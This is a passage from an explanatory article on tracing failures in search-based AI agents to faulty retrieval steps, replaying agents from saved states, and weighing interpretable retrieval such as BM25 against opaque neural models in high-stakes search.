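Across 51 such failures that began at the second search, reading the log found the fault 49% of the time and repairing one search found it 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. A third method, which repaired a search and then had the agent redo everything after it, found the fault only 14% of the time, probably because it tried the first search before the second. Restarting from the first search also replaced the faulty second one, which corrected the answer, so the method wrongly identified the first search as the fault.

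The benchmark has no control in which the agent continues from the same point without a fault. The agent chose its words partly at random, so some of the failures may not have been caused by the altered search.

Engineers can also replay their own systems from a saved step. At each step, the software saves the text so far, the search results, the model version and its settings. To test a suspicious page, an engineer loads the state saved just after the agent found it, removes the page and lets the agent continue. Even without the page, the agent may search for the same thing, because it may write its next query from memory.

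One replay proves little. If the agent gives a wrong answer in eight of ten replays with the page and three of ten without it, the page seems to raise the failure rate by about 50 percentage points, but the agent also fails fairly often without it. The replays should search a frozen copy of the collection so that a change on the web isn't mistaken for an effect of the page.

### Using interpretable models from the start

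All these measures leave an opaque model somewhere in the system. Some researchers think that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She also argued that interpretable models are often just as accurate on structured data with meaningful variables. By this reasoning, a doctor searching treatment guidelines would do better with a word-based search that shows the original sections than with a fluent answer of uncertain origin.

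The reply is that search works on ordinary language, where simple models can miss a great deal. On Natural Questions, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer far more often than BM25. If BM25 misses a warning about a drug, its clear ranking formula won't help the patient. Torres and colleagues report that their system sorted the synthetic bank alerts better than written rules and other machine-learning models.

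The gap varies. BM25 did better than the dense retriever on SQuAD and matched the small neural ranker in tests by Lu and colleagues. An institution therefore has to compare the options on its own documents and count the cases that matter most, because a small average gain may not justify losing the ability to explain a serious error.

The case for interpretability is stronger for the writing step than for retrieval. An opaque retriever may find a warning that BM25 would miss, and a doctor can then read it in full. An opaque model that writes an answer from the retrieved pages can leave that warning out, and it can't recover one the retriever missed. In high-stakes search, it therefore often makes sense to use the best available retriever, show exact extracts and let readers draw their own conclusions, even though this takes them longer.
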